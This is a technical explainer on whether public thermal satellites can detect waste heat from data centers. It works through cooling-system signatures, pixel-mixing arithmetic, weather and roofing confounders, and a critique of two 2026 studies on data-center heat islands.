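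The 45 °C figure is an upper limit, and operators have reasons to stay below it. Warmer chips leak more current and so draw more power. Zhang and colleagues, using measurements from current chips, found that total energy use was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, both with evaporative cooling. They could not tell whether Rubin chips would behave the same way. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* adds that air still removes about 20 percent or more of the heat in racks that combine liquid and air cooling. The air cooling needs cooler water, so a site may use dry coolers for its AI chips and evaporative cooling for everything else.

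### Colossus and other mixed sites

xAI's Colossus, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists identified them in an ordinary visible-light satellite image from 19 October 2025. The towers are large blocks with a row of big fans on top, and the chillers are smaller units with many small fans. Going by the coordinates the Federation gives, the two groups are roughly 300 metres apart.

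The chillers and cooling towers would look very different in a thermal image. Suppose a humid Memphis afternoon at 33 °C has a wet-bulb temperature of 26 °C. With the same assumptions as before, the tower water would be between 30 and 36 °C, and the exhaust would leave at about 33 °C, the same temperature as the surrounding air. The chillers' coils, at perhaps 48 °C, would be easy to see. If the operator moved some of the load from the chillers to the towers, the visible heat would fall even though the computers kept running.

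Even with the temperature of every surface at Colossus, an analyst would still need to know how the operator divides the heat between the two cooling systems. Visible images can show which equipment is there, but water records or the operator's own data would be better evidence of how much heat each one carries.

The table compares the systems under the assumptions used above. Except for once-through cooling, the temperatures are relative to the outside air. Sunlit ground is often much hotter than that air.

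| System | Afternoon at 30 °C, wet bulb 20 °C | Night at −5 °C | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | 10 to 17 °C warmer | 10 °C warmer with fans at full speed; 33 °C or more if the operator keeps the water hot | Fan speed changes the temperature at constant load |
| Air-cooled chiller | Coils about 15 °C warmer | Little contrast if idle; clearly warmer if running | Other equipment may be carrying the heat |
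| Water-assisted dry cooler | About 2 °C warmer when wet, 10 °C when dry | Same as a dry cooler | Turning the water on resembles a drop in power |
| Cooling tower | About 3 °C cooler inside the fan openings | About 14 °C warmer, less through fog | Weather can reverse the contrast at constant load |
| Once-through cooling | Up to about 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water at the outfall | Similar | Mixing, a deep outfall or another warm discharge nearby |

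## Are Landsat and other public satellites sharp enough?

Landsat's thermal camera averages the temperature over patches of ground 100 metres on a side. The example facility's 3,000-square-metre fan deck covers at most 30 percent of such a patch, so a deck 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the recorded temperature by at most about 3 °C. Ordinary roofs, roads and lawns often differ from one another by more than that.

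### Public thermal sensors in December 2026

| Sensor | Thermal resolution | Revisit | Local time of overpass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m, delivered on a 30 m grid | 16 days each, 8 days together | About 10 am | Both operating |
| ASTER, on Terra | 90 m | About 16 days | 10:30 am until 2020, then drifting to about 9 am | Thermal camera off since January 2026 |
| ECOSTRESS, on the space station | About 70 m | Irregular | Varies, day and night | Operating |
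| VIIRS, on NOAA-20 and NOAA-21 | 375 m and 750 m | Daily or better | About 1:30 pm and 1:30 am | Operating; a third VIIRS, on Suomi NPP, stopped in November 2026 |
| MODIS, on Terra and Aqua | 1 km | One to two days | Terra about 9 am; Aqua originally 1:30 pm | Terra operating in September 2026; both orbits drifting |

The Landsat figures come from the dataset *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (Starfeldt, Molina and colleagues, 2026). ASTER, on NASA's Terra satellite, was a close match for Landsat until Terra ran short of power. Its thermal imaging ended on 16 January (NASA, *Terra ASTER's TIR Instrument Permanently Turned Off; VNIR Data Collection Resumes*, 2026), and turning off the thermal control system in February ruled out any recovery (Ramsayer, *Terra Adjusts Instrument Operations to Extend Mission Life*).

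ECOSTRESS has the smallest thermal pixels in the table and can observe at night, but its visits are irregular because of the space station's orbit. NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026) reports more than 230 scenes a day and a proposal presented in April to extend the mission.

VIIRS and MODIS image the Earth more often than Landsat but in less detail. NASA's *MODIS To VIIRS Transition* lists a swath of 3,040 kilometres for VIIRS, wide enough to cover the whole Earth every day. MODIS data are also hard to compare across years, because the satellites that carry the instrument, Terra and Aqua, have drifted. NASA's *MODIS* (2026) reports that this drift has changed the size of the pixels and the time of day they sample, so an apparent change in a site's temperature may come from the satellite.

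Sharper public satellites are on the way:

- **TRISHNA**, a French-Indian mission, should launch in 2027 with 60-metre thermal pixels, according to Gamet, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *The TRISHNA Mission*. CNES's *TRISHNA*, the French space agency's page, gives a visit every three days at the equator, at 12:30 pm.
- **LSTM**, a pair of European satellites, will deliver 50-metre pixels. ESA's *LSTM* plans launches from 2028, while WMO's *Satellite*, a World Meteorological Organization entry last updated in January 2025, lists 2029 or later.
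- **EAGLE-TIR** is the new name of NASA's SBG thermal mission. NASA's *EAGLE* promises images of the entire globe every two days, day and night, and puts the launch two to three years after that of a sister satellite. Intuitive Machines (2026), which is supplying the sister's spacecraft, gives 2028 as its target, so EAGLE-TIR should follow in about 2030 or 2031.
- **Landsat 10**, formerly Landsat Next, will have 60-metre thermal pixels and return every 18 days. USGS's *Landsat 10* expects a launch in 2031. NASA (2026) planned to award the spacecraft contract on 30 December 2026.

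### Why the 30-metre grid adds no detail

USGS distributes Landsat's thermal images on a 30-metre grid to match the satellite's visible-light images. Each 100-metre thermal measurement covers about eleven grid cells. Software fills the cells by interpolating between measurements, which makes the image smoother but adds no information. Eleven warm cells over a row of roofs may therefore come from a single warm measurement, and an analyst who counts them separately will greatly overstate the evidence.

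The limit is partly optical. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, and longer wavelengths spread more. From height H, a telescope of width D can separate objects at wavelength λ only if they are at least about 1.22 · λ · H / D apart. Landsat's thermal telescope is about 11 centimetres wide and flies at 705 kilometres, so at a wavelength of 10.9 micrometres the limit is about 85 metres. In green light, the same telescope could separate objects about 4 metres apart.

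*30-meter Land Surface Temperature from Landsat via Progressive Self-Training Downscaling* (2026) is one of many papers on recovering finer temperatures from coarse thermal images, and NASA JPL's *Welcome to ECOSTRESS* shows a map of a Wisconsin forest that software had sharpened from 70 to 10 metres. Such methods commonly learn how temperature relates to features in sharper visible or near-infrared images, such as vegetation, and use those features to estimate how temperature varies within each coarse pixel. This works for trees and fields but works poorly for a fan deck, which looks much the same in visible light whether the computers are idle or busy.

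### The mixed-pixel rule

Suppose warm equipment covers a fraction f of a pixel and is ΔT degrees warmer than everything else in it, which has temperature T. If all the surfaces have the same emissivity, the camera receives:

L_pixel = f · L(T + ΔT) + (1 − f) · L(T)

Over a few degrees, the radiation L rises almost in a straight line, so L(T + ΔT) is roughly L(T) + s · ΔT, where s is the extra radiation per degree. Substituting gives L_pixel ≈ L(T) + s · f · ΔT. A uniform patch of ground f · ΔT warmer than T would produce the same reading, so:

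pixel warming ≈ f · ΔT

The example deck covers 3,000 of the 10,000 square metres in a Landsat pixel. If it falls entirely inside one pixel, f is 0.3 and the pixel warms by 3 °C (3.1 °C using the exact radiation curve). If it is centred on the corner where four pixels meet, each pixel contains 750 square metres of it and warms by 0.75 °C. A 10-megawatt site with the same design has a deck a tenth the size, so it would warm a single pixel by 0.3 °C, or four pixels by 0.075 °C each.

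Field measurements support the 10-degree contrast. Arizona State University researchers drove temperature sensors around four Phoenix-area data centers of 36 to 169 megawatts in the summer and autumn of 2025. Data-center condenser arrays discharge air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) hotter than the outside air, according to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*. If the deck were as warm as that exhaust, the example facility would warm one Landsat pixel by 2.3 to 4.2 °C. Phoenix is a hot desert city, though, and the team plans to measure at more times and in more kinds of weather, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

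A square deck of 3,000 square metres is about 55 metres on a side. If its position on the 100-metre grid is random, it has only about a one-in-five chance of falling entirely within one pixel. Averaged over all positions, its warmest pixel would gain about 2.2 °C. Landsat doesn't sample exactly the same points on each pass, so the contrast could vary from one date to another even if the site's power stayed constant. Adding up the excess warmth over a block of pixels removes most of this variation but also includes more background.

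Coolers are rarely arranged in a square. A row of them 15 metres wide and 200 metres long, beside a data hall, would warm two pixels by at most 1.5 °C each.

The calculation gives very different results across the public satellites:

| Pixel | 100 MW, whole deck in one pixel | 100 MW, deck split evenly over four | 10 MW, whole deck in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (LSTM, planned) | Up to 10 °C | 3 °C | 1.2 °C |
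| 60 m (TRISHNA and Landsat 10, planned) | 8.3 °C | 2.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 70 m (ECOSTRESS) | 6.1 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 100 m (Landsat 8 and 9) | 3 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 375 m (VIIRS, finer bands) | 0.21 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.02 °C |
| 500 m | 0.12 °C | 0.03 °C | 0.01 °C |
| 1 km (MODIS) | 0.03 °C | 0.01 °C | 0.003 °C |

It would take about 2.5 gigawatts of dry cooling inside a 500-metre pixel to warm it by 3 °C. At this scale, construction can easily warm the pixel more than the computers do. If builders covered half of a farmland pixel with roofs and roads that were 5 °C warmer in the sun, the pixel would warm by 2.5 °C, about 20 times as much as the example facility's coolers would add.

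Geostationary weather satellites take images often enough that they could in principle follow a site's load through the day. The American GOES satellites take one at least every ten minutes, but their thermal pixels are 2 kilometres across, so the example facility would change a pixel's temperature by less than 0.01 °C.

Landsat 7, whose surface-temperature record runs from 1999 to 2022, had sharper thermal pixels than its successors. NSW Government's *Landsat Thermal Data* lists 60 metres for Landsat 7 and 120 metres for Landsat 4 and 5. The example deck could have warmed a Landsat 7 pixel by 8.3 °C, so an analyst who switched to Landsat 8 partway through a site's history might mistake the change in resolution for cooling.

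The straight-line rule underestimates radiation from very hot equipment. At Landsat's wavelength, metal at 300 °C radiates almost ten times as much as ground at 22 °C, while the rule predicts about five times as much. A 10-square-metre turbine outlet at 300 °C would warm a Landsat pixel by nearly 0.6 °C, as much as 560 square metres of fan deck would.

### Noise, error and background

At ordinary temperatures, the random noise in Landsat 8's thermal camera is about 0.05 °C, well below the 0.3 °C that a 10-megawatt data center could add to one pixel, so sensor noise alone would not hide the site.

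Errors in the estimated surface temperature are much larger. USGS stores the values in steps of 0.0034 °C, but the errors in Cook and Schott's clear-sky tests over water had a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. Water is an easy surface to measure, and NASA (2026), answering questions from a training course, describes lakes as highly reliable test sites. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities, assumes Landsat is accurate to about 3 °C, and less accurate in urban areas than in the countryside.

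An error of 3 °C would hide the example facility's signal if an analyst needed the site's absolute temperature. Comparing the site with its neighbours removes most of the atmospheric error, because pixels a few hundred metres apart lie under nearly the same air. Emissivity errors remain because they vary from roof to roof. USGS also warns that its surface-temperature product can show "blockiness" over small targets, which would include a cooling yard.

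Background variation is the main limit. On a sunny morning, asphalt can easily be 10 °C warmer than grass. A car park of 3,000 square metres, with room for about 120 cars, would then warm a grassy pixel as much as the example facility's fan deck. Metal roofs can have the opposite effect. In the earlier winter example, a galvanized roof appeared about 6 °C too cold after a standard correction. If such a roof covered half of the pixel, it would lower the temperature estimate by 3 °C and cancel out the deck's warming.

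Comparing the same pixel before and after a site starts up removes most of the permanent background. Suppose the temperature difference between the site and similar buildings nearby varies by 1.5 °C from image to image for reasons unrelated to the computers. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass about 46 times a year. If clouds spoil half of those passes, 23 usable images remain, and the average of 23 independent differences has an error of 1.5 / √23, or about 0.3 °C. The change between one year's average and the next would then have an error of about 0.44 °C. Requiring a change twice that size gives a detection limit of about 0.9 °C, which corresponds to a 30-megawatt site if its deck fits in one pixel and about 120 megawatts if the deck splits evenly over four.

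These limits are optimistic. Operators seldom leave a finished building idle for a year, and earlier images show a field or a building site. With three months of images before startup and three months after, the limits rise to roughly 60 and 240 megawatts. The errors may also be correlated, because a wet spring or a change of season affects many images in the same way.

Night images would avoid sunlit car parks, but USGS can't process Landsat's night scenes into surface temperature because the method needs visible-light data taken at the same time. Analysts can still use brightness temperature from those scenes.

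### The QTS Atlanta image

Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat 8 to observe a data center, QTS Atlanta 1. Their 2025 poster, published by HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, shows thermal imagery of the site from 1 January to 1 June 2022. They reported that the surrounding infrastructure was "visibly cooler" than the data center, which they said helps in understanding the facility's excess heat.

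The image suggests that a large data center can stand out in Landsat data, but it is much weaker evidence that the warmth came from the computers. The poster's text gives no temperatures, electrical load or comparison with a similar building used for something else. Waste heat could explain the contrast, but so could sunlight and roofing material, since a large roof in the late-morning sun can be warmer than nearby trees and paler roofs even with nothing running underneath it. The 100-metre pixels would also blend the roof with any coolers on or beside it.

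Friedland and Holloway presented the image as exploratory and planned to examine how the heat signatures of several data centers had changed over time. A building with a known start-up date, or a large recorded change in load, would make a better test, particularly if compared with a warehouse with the same kind of roof. Their later poster, *Satellite Thermal Imaging for Solar Infrastructure Assessment*, concerns solar farms and had funding from NASA and QTS. It gives 5 metres or finer as the resolution needed to inspect solar panels, and no public thermal satellite comes close to that. A row of dry coolers 2.5 metres wide is a similarly small target.

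### How large must a site be?

Landsat effectively cannot detect a 10-megawatt dry-cooled data center. Even with perfect placement, the data center's 0.3 °C signal is smaller than the temperature difference between two ordinary car parks, and it would still be below the 0.9 °C limit after averaging a year of images. ECOSTRESS would double the signal to 0.6 °C, but its irregular visits make averaging harder.

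Between about 30 and 100 megawatts, detection depends on having good images from before and after start-up, and on little else at the site changing in between. An analyst who already knew where the coolers were could look for a change in only those pixels. A single image would be very hard to interpret.

A dry-cooled site of about 100 megawatts or more could plausibly show up in Landsat images if its coolers stand close together. If the example facility's coolers stood evenly spaced across a 50,000-square-metre roof, they would cover 6 percent of it and warm each pixel by only 0.6 °C.

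A gigawatt site would have about 30,000 square metres of fan deck. If the coolers covered a third of their yard, the yard would span 90,000 square metres, or nine Landsat pixels, each about 3.3 °C warmer than it would otherwise be. A larger site mostly warms more pixels instead of making each one hotter, but nine warm pixels that appear at start-up and match the position of the coolers would be much more convincing than one.

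Evaporative cooling can erase this advantage. The power-plant cooling tower that Sobecki and colleagues modelled shed 400 to 700 megawatts through fan openings totalling about 940 square metres. If those openings all fell in one Landsat pixel and were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's temperature by about 0.9 °C. If they were 3 °C cooler, as on the dry summer afternoon described earlier, they would lower it by 0.3 °C. An evaporatively cooled data center drawing several hundred megawatts could therefore produce a weaker signal in Landsat images than a dry-cooled site a quarter of its size.

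## How do sunlight, weather and season mislead?

On a clear summer morning, an empty warehouse with a black roof can appear more than 20 °C hotter in Landsat data than a working 100-megawatt data center. By the time Landsat passes over in mid-morning, the sun has been heating roofs for hours.

### One site over 24 hours

Suppose the example facility has a white roof and stands beside an empty warehouse with a black one. Each roof warms until it loses heat as fast as it absorbs it. With the 15 watts per square metre per degree used earlier for a light wind, and roughly another 70 watts lost to a clear sky, a thin, insulated roof settles within an hour or so at:

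T_roof − T_air = (a · S − 70) / 15

S is the sunlight in watts per square metre, and a is the fraction the roof absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.3 for white. The table assumes a clear summer day, with sunlight of 600 watts per square metre at 10 am and 800 at 1 pm, and coolers that run at constant load and fan speed. All temperatures are relative to the air temperature.

| Time | Black roof, empty warehouse | White roof, data hall | Top of the running coolers |
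|---|---|---|---|
| 5 am | 5 °C cooler | 5 °C cooler | 10 °C warmer |
| 10 am | 31 °C warmer | 7 °C warmer | about 10 °C warmer |
| 1 pm | 43 °C warmer | 11 °C warmer | about 10 °C warmer |
| 10 pm | 5 °C cooler | 5 °C cooler | 10 °C warmer |

Measured roof temperatures reach similar extremes. *Development of a Green Roof Environmental Monitoring and Meteorological Network* reports black roofs in New York nearing 80 °C in summer. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) gives the example of a dark roof at 60 °C when the air is 35 °C.

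At 10 am, a Landsat pixel that lies entirely on the warehouse is 31 °C warmer than the air. A data-center pixel that is 30 percent fan deck and 70 percent white roof is only about 8 °C warmer than the air. At 5 am, the data-center pixel is 4.5 °C warmer than the warehouse pixel.

Heavy materials respond more slowly than thin roofs. *Thermal and microclimatic behavior of OASIS schoolyard paving materials* (2024) reports a laboratory test in which asphalt under a lamp rose from 25 to 57 °C over eight hours and then released its heat slowly. Wood chips levelled off after four or five hours and cooled almost at once when the lamp went off. Soil falls somewhere between, depending on its moisture. Wetter soil changes temperature less.

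The warm spots on a thermal map change between day and night. In the ECOSTRESS images of Los Angeles in *Contemporary income inequality outweighs historic redlining in shaping intra-urban heat disparities*, large warehouses stand out in daytime, while roads and a shipping dock stand out at night. An analyst looking for a data center at 10 pm would have to distinguish it from car parks that are still warm.

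### Why the hours before dawn are best

By the end of the night, most of the day's heat has gone and the sun has not yet added more. *Estimation of apparent thermal inertia of roofing materials from aerial thermal imagery* (Mandanici, Lo Grasso and colleagues, 2024) describes two thermal-camera flights over Bologna, Italy, in March 2017, one just after noon and one at about 1 am. Temperature sensors were also taped to several roofs. Six of the roofs ranged from 28 to 47 °C at midday but only from 6.8 to 9.1 °C that night, so the spread shrank from 19 degrees to about 2. A fan deck 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would be obvious among those roofs at night but not at midday.

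Public sensors seldom provide night thermal images at a useful resolution. Landsat records night scenes only by special request, according to USGS's *The Landsat 8/9 Long Term Acquisition Plan for Earth’s continental landmasses* (2025). USGS reports that these requests are increasing, including some for particular cities, and it puts the images in its public archive. VIIRS passes over every night, but its pixels are too coarse for most sites.

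ECOSTRESS is the best public option for imaging before dawn. NASA says it returns every three to five days, or 73 to 122 times a year. If those visits fell evenly around the clock, 9 to 15 would come in the three hours before dawn, and cloud might spoil half of them. Its images are also misplaced by about 50 metres on average, so the fan deck can appear in a neighbouring pixel on the next visit.

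### Errors from roofs and air

Different roofing materials can look several degrees apart at the same temperature. Mandanici and colleagues used emissivities of 0.70 for sheet metal, 0.88 for clay tiles, 0.91 for bitumen and 0.96 for gravel. By NASA's rule of thumb, an emissivity error of 1.5 percent shifts the estimated temperature by about 1 °C, so software that treated a bitumen roof as gravel would make it look about 3 °C too cold. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues, 2025) puts the total error in satellite surface temperatures in cities at 3 to 5 °C or more.

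Wind cools sunlit roofs. In a wind of 5 metres a second, a roof sheds about 30 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, instead of 15, so the black warehouse roof at 10 am would be 16 °C warmer than the air instead of 31. The coolers' temperature changes much less because their fans already move far more air than the breeze does. An analyst comparing a calm day with a windy one could conclude that the data center had warmed relative to its neighbours.

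Humid air weakens the thermal contrast between surfaces and emits thermal radiation of its own. If the air transmits 90 percent of the radiation on a dry winter day and 60 percent on a humid summer day, a 3 °C difference between two pixels would appear as 2.7 °C in winter and 1.8 °C in summer, before any correction. Comparing the site with a nearby area cancels the radiation added by the air but does not restore the lost contrast.

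### Cloud, rain and snow

Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, but thin cloud is more misleading because the image still looks normal. A thin, high cloud at −40 °C that absorbs 5 percent of the radiation from the ground would make a 22 °C surface look about 2 °C too cold. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) warns of such underestimates and of cloud shadows, which leave temporary cold patches on sunlit ground.

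Lasting shade can make surfaces much colder. On a winter day in Japan with the air at 8 °C, *Airborne and Terrestrial Observations of the Thermal Environment of Urban Areas* found roofs at 30 °C and asphalt at about 25 °C in the sun, but pavement at 2 to 3 °C in the shadow of a high-rise. A cooling yard on the north side of a tall data hall could be in shade all winter and in sun all summer.

Clouds are also harder to detect at night. Detection software usually relies partly on visible light, and NASA notes that low, warm clouds can be nearly the same temperature as the ground beneath them.

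Rain cools surfaces by evaporation, but it can also make bare metal look warmer and closer to its true temperature, because a film of water has a high emissivity. The galvanized roof in the earlier example was at 20 °C but had a brightness temperature of about 12 °C. If it were wet all over and still at 20 °C, its brightness temperature would be about 19 °C. Someone comparing images from before and after a shower might mistake this 7 °C rise for heat from the computers.

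Snow makes the background more uniform, and its surface can't be warmer than 0 °C, so running coolers should stand out well against it. However, a car park cleared of snow will also stand out in the sun.

### Season and the cooling plant

Warm features contrast most with their surroundings on winter nights, according to the USGS, which cites experience with hot springs in Yellowstone National Park. In the same work, the geologist Greg Vaughan noticed a patch of warm pixels in a Landsat night image from April 2017 that matched nothing on the map. Before concluding that it was a new thermal area, Vaughan had to rule out a thawing lake, which would also look warm beside frozen land. Data centers often have storm water ponds, which can stay warmer than the surrounding ground on a cold night.

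Plants complicate daytime comparisons between seasons. According to NASA, forested land is 10 to 20 °C cooler than urban surfaces because trees evaporate so much water. Bare soil or a harvested field can be hotter than the city next to it. If farmers harvest the fields around a data center in August, the site will seem to cool relative to its surroundings even if its load has not changed.

A site's heat may also seem to follow the seasons because its control system adjusts the chillers, water use and fan speeds to the outdoor temperature, even when the load stays constant.

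### How many clear images are there in a year?

The earlier estimate of 23 usable Landsat images a year, which assumes that cloud spoils half the passes of both satellites, is about six every three months. With only one satellite, which returns every 16 days, there would be 11 a year. Sites where the strips from neighbouring orbits overlap get more images.

Records from New York suggest that this estimate is about right. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) began with 60 daytime temperature scenes from 2022, covering two neighbouring strips. Discarding eight scenes with less than 10 percent usable area left 52, or about 26 per strip. Any single building would have been clear in fewer than that.

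Clear images come from sunny days, when solar heating is strongest, and may cluster in one season, so they are not a random sample of the year. A site with 23 clear images could have 15 from the summer and two from the winter.

### Removing the sun and the weather

An analyst can remove most of these effects by comparing the site with similar buildings and with its own past:

1. Use a sharp visible-light image to mark the pixels that contain the coolers before looking at any temperatures. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whichever pixels happen to be warm.
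2. Choose several control buildings of similar size, colour and roofing material, close enough to share the same weather. Distance matters: Engel, Millard-Ball and Turner (2023), in *Contributions of roads to surface temperature*, found median summer temperatures from 29 °C in one part of greater Los Angeles to 48 °C in another.
3. Subtract the average temperature of the controls from that of the site in every image. This removes most of the effect of air temperature, haze and the sun's height on that day.
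4. Compare that difference before and after the computers start. Suppose the site averages 21 °C and the controls 20 °C beforehand, and in a colder season afterwards they average 13.5 °C and 10 °C. The site has become 7.5 °C colder, but its lead over the controls has grown from 1 to 3.5 °C, so the estimated effect is 2.5 °C.
5. Prefer night images, and compare day only with day and night only with night.
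6. Match the weather. Pair images from the same season with similar air temperature, humidity and wind, and leave out those taken soon after rain or snow.
7. Average over as many dates as possible, then repeat the whole procedure on a control building as if it were the data center. If an ordinary warehouse also appears to start up, the method is picking up something other than computers.

The fourth step also removes most of the error from emissivity. Mandanici and colleagues assumed the wrong emissivity for one roof. Their temperature estimates for it were 26 °C too low at midday and 23 °C too low at night, but the estimated difference between day and night was off by less than 3 °C. The errors don't cancel if the operator repaints the roof between images or if the roof is wet in one of them.

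Matching images by weather leaves fewer to average. If only a third remain, their standard deviation must fall by more than 42 percent for the average to become more precise. With 11 images a year, there may be no matches at all.

### Why construction needs its own stage

Images from before a data center opens often show a field or a forest, so a simple before-and-after comparison measures the effects of construction and computing together. Suppose the example facility replaces a crop that is 2 °C warmer than the air at 10 am. At the finished site, the white roof is 7 °C warmer than the air, and the idle coolers, heated by the sun, might be about 10 °C warmer than the air. A Landsat pixel that is 30 percent coolers and 70 percent roof would then rise from 2 to about 8 °C above the air temperature before anyone turned on a computer.

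Starting the computers would hardly change that morning reading, because the sun has already made the coolers about as warm as their exhaust would make them. The earlier calculation of a 3 °C signal for Landsat assumed that idle coolers would match the temperature of their surroundings, which is much more accurate at night. Before dawn, idle coolers would be about 5 °C colder than the air and running ones 10 °C warmer, so start-up would raise the same pixel by about 4.5 °C.

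In a desert, bare, dry soil is often hotter by day than a pale roof, so a site could look cooler after its data center opens, even at full load.

The comparison therefore needs three stages: the original land, the finished site before its computers start, and the site in operation. Only the change between the second and third stages can be evidence of waste heat. Researchers have applied this kind of design to data centers around Tokyo.

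The middle stage may be short or hard to date. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data-center advisory firm Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) points out that operators power up their sites gradually. An abrupt rise in temperature is therefore more likely to come from construction, while the computers' heat should build up over months. Gradual start-up also means some halls may be running while builders are still paving outside others.

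If a site has no clean middle stage, another site can stand in for it. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* used this approach for air pollution. To check whether construction could explain the increase, the researchers examined the site while it was being built, before the turbines arrived, and a second large campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. They compared both with the same months of 2024. A thermal study could use a data center that is still an empty shell, or a new warehouse built on similar land in the same year.

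## Do satellite records show data centers warming the ground?

In March 2026, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues) reported that the ground around data centers becomes about 2 °C warmer when they start operating. In November, a study led by Jiawei Jing reported that the ground at data centers near Tokyo became about 2 °C cooler by day and hardly changed at night. Both teams used satellite measurements of land surface temperature. Their results were opposite largely because they compared the data centers with different things, and neither result is good evidence of heat from computers.

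### The 2 °C estimate

Marinoni's team used a MODIS record covering 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. MODIS measures surface temperature in 1-kilometre pixels, so software estimated the finer detail. The researchers averaged the readings by month, removed the seasonal cycle and discarded outliers. They had the locations of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, because factories, heated homes and roads also warm the ground in a city. After cleaning, 6,733 data points remained.

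They compared each site with its own past:

Δᵢ(k) = Tᵢ − (Tᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ₋₂ + … + Tᵢ₋ₖ) / k

Here Tᵢ is the average surface temperature in month i, where month 0 is when the data center started operating, and k is the number of earlier months in the baseline. If, after seasonal adjustment, the ground averaged 20 °C over the five years before opening (k = 60) and 22 °C in the opening month, the rise would be 2 °C.

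The average rise across all the sites was 2.07 °C. Individual rises ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and the researchers put most between 1.5 and 2.4 °C. They then repeated the subtraction for rings of land farther out. The rise was 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres from the data center, fell to 30 percent of its central value by 7 kilometres, and disappeared at about 10 kilometres.

Finally, they laid a population map over the results and counted 343 million people living within 10 kilometres of a site. This number is easy to misread because about half the area of a 10-kilometre circle lies more than 7 kilometres from the centre, where the estimated rise is about 0.6 °C or less. The 9 °C figure often reported with it comes from the most extreme site. The estimated rise is also in ground temperature, while people mostly feel air temperature.

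### No control sites and no construction stage

The formula measures how much a place changed, whatever the cause. Marinoni and colleagues had no control sites, such as new warehouses of similar size or nearby farmland that stayed farmland, so they could not subtract the changes that any new building causes or that would have happened anyway.

They also did not treat construction as a separate stage. Their baseline mixes the original land with the building site, and their "after" is a finished data center with its roofs, roads and coolers in place. The difference between the two combines the effects of construction and computing, which the three-stage comparison described earlier would have separated.

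The team excluded dense cities to link the warming more closely to data centers, but this makes it harder to separate waste heat from the effects of construction. Data centers outside cities usually replace fields or woods, where construction changes the surface most, while those in cities often replace other buildings.

In the paper's favour, the temperature rise hardly depends on the length of the baseline. It averaged 2.03 °C against the previous 12 months, 2.06 °C against the previous three years and 2.12 °C against the previous ten. If slow regional warming were the cause, the ten-year figure would be much larger than the one-year figure. CP24's *scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026) reports that the researchers filtered out global warming, but the paper describes no step that removes a long-term trend, so the baseline comparison is better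 evidence against a climate trend.

But the same numbers are hard to explain by any physical cause, because nearly the whole rise appeared in the opening month, whether the baseline was one year or ten. Suppose construction warmed the ground by 2 °C, building up evenly over the year before opening. The previous 12 months would then have averaged about 1 °C warmer than the original field, so the rise against them would be only about 1 °C. Waste heat would also build up gradually, because operators fill their halls with servers over months or years.

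No site cooled, which is also odd. Weather alone commonly makes a month 1 °C warmer or colder than normal. If the true rise averaged 2.07 °C and monthly weather had a standard deviation of 1 °C, about 2 percent of the 6,733 data points, or roughly 130, should have shown cooling. Sites where pale roofs replaced hot, bare soil should also have cooled.

The data processing might explain both oddities. Cleaning removed about a fifth of the sites, and the paper gives no rule for identifying outliers. If the rule tended to discard sites that had not warmed, the average would be too high. This is only a possibility, but a jump this sharp and uniform needs some explanation other than heat.

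### Is there enough heat?

The size of the affected area allows a simpler test. According to Judge, most of the sites are facilities of around 10 to 20 megawatts that predate the AI boom, although the paper calls them "AI hyperscalers", a name that usually refers to the largest cloud companies. A circle of 10 kilometres radius covers 314 square kilometres. The heat of a 20-megawatt site spread over that circle is:

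20,000,000 W / 314,000,000 m² ≈ 0.06 W/m²

Midday sunlight is more than 10,000 times as strong as the waste heat. If all the waste heat entered the ground, and the ground could lose it only by radiating 5.8 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the land would warm by about 0.01 °C. The actual warming would be smaller because the air would also carry heat away.

The test can also be run in reverse, by estimating the heat needed to produce the warming. If the ground warms by 2.07 °C at the centre, 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres, 0.6 °C at 7 kilometres and nothing at 10, the average rise within 10 kilometres is about 0.65 °C. Keeping the ground that much warmer takes at least 3.8 watts per square metre, or 1.2 gigawatts over the whole circle, which is 60 times the heat from a 20-megawatt site.

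Jing's study made a similar calculation. It found that warming on the scale Marinoni's team reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release, depending on the size of the site, according to an announcement from the journal's publisher (Harper, 2026, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*). By the estimate above, a 100-megawatt data center would fall short by a factor of 12, which is within Jing's range.

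The energy test is much less decisive close to the site. Spread over one 500-metre grid cell, 20 megawatts is 80 watts per square metre, which could warm the cell by about 5 °C in a light wind if all of it went into the ground. So a 2 °C rise there does not violate the conservation of energy. But the fans blow nearly all the heat into the air, and by the mixed-pixel rule, a 20-megawatt site's coolers would warm a 500-metre cell by only about 0.02 °C.

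The test also does not rule out warming around very dense clusters. A circle with a 10-kilometre radius containing 2 gigawatts of data centers would receive an average of 6.4 watts of waste heat per square metre, enough in principle to warm the ground by several tenths of a degree. But few places have that much capacity, so they could hardly account for an average rise of 2 °C across thousands of sites.

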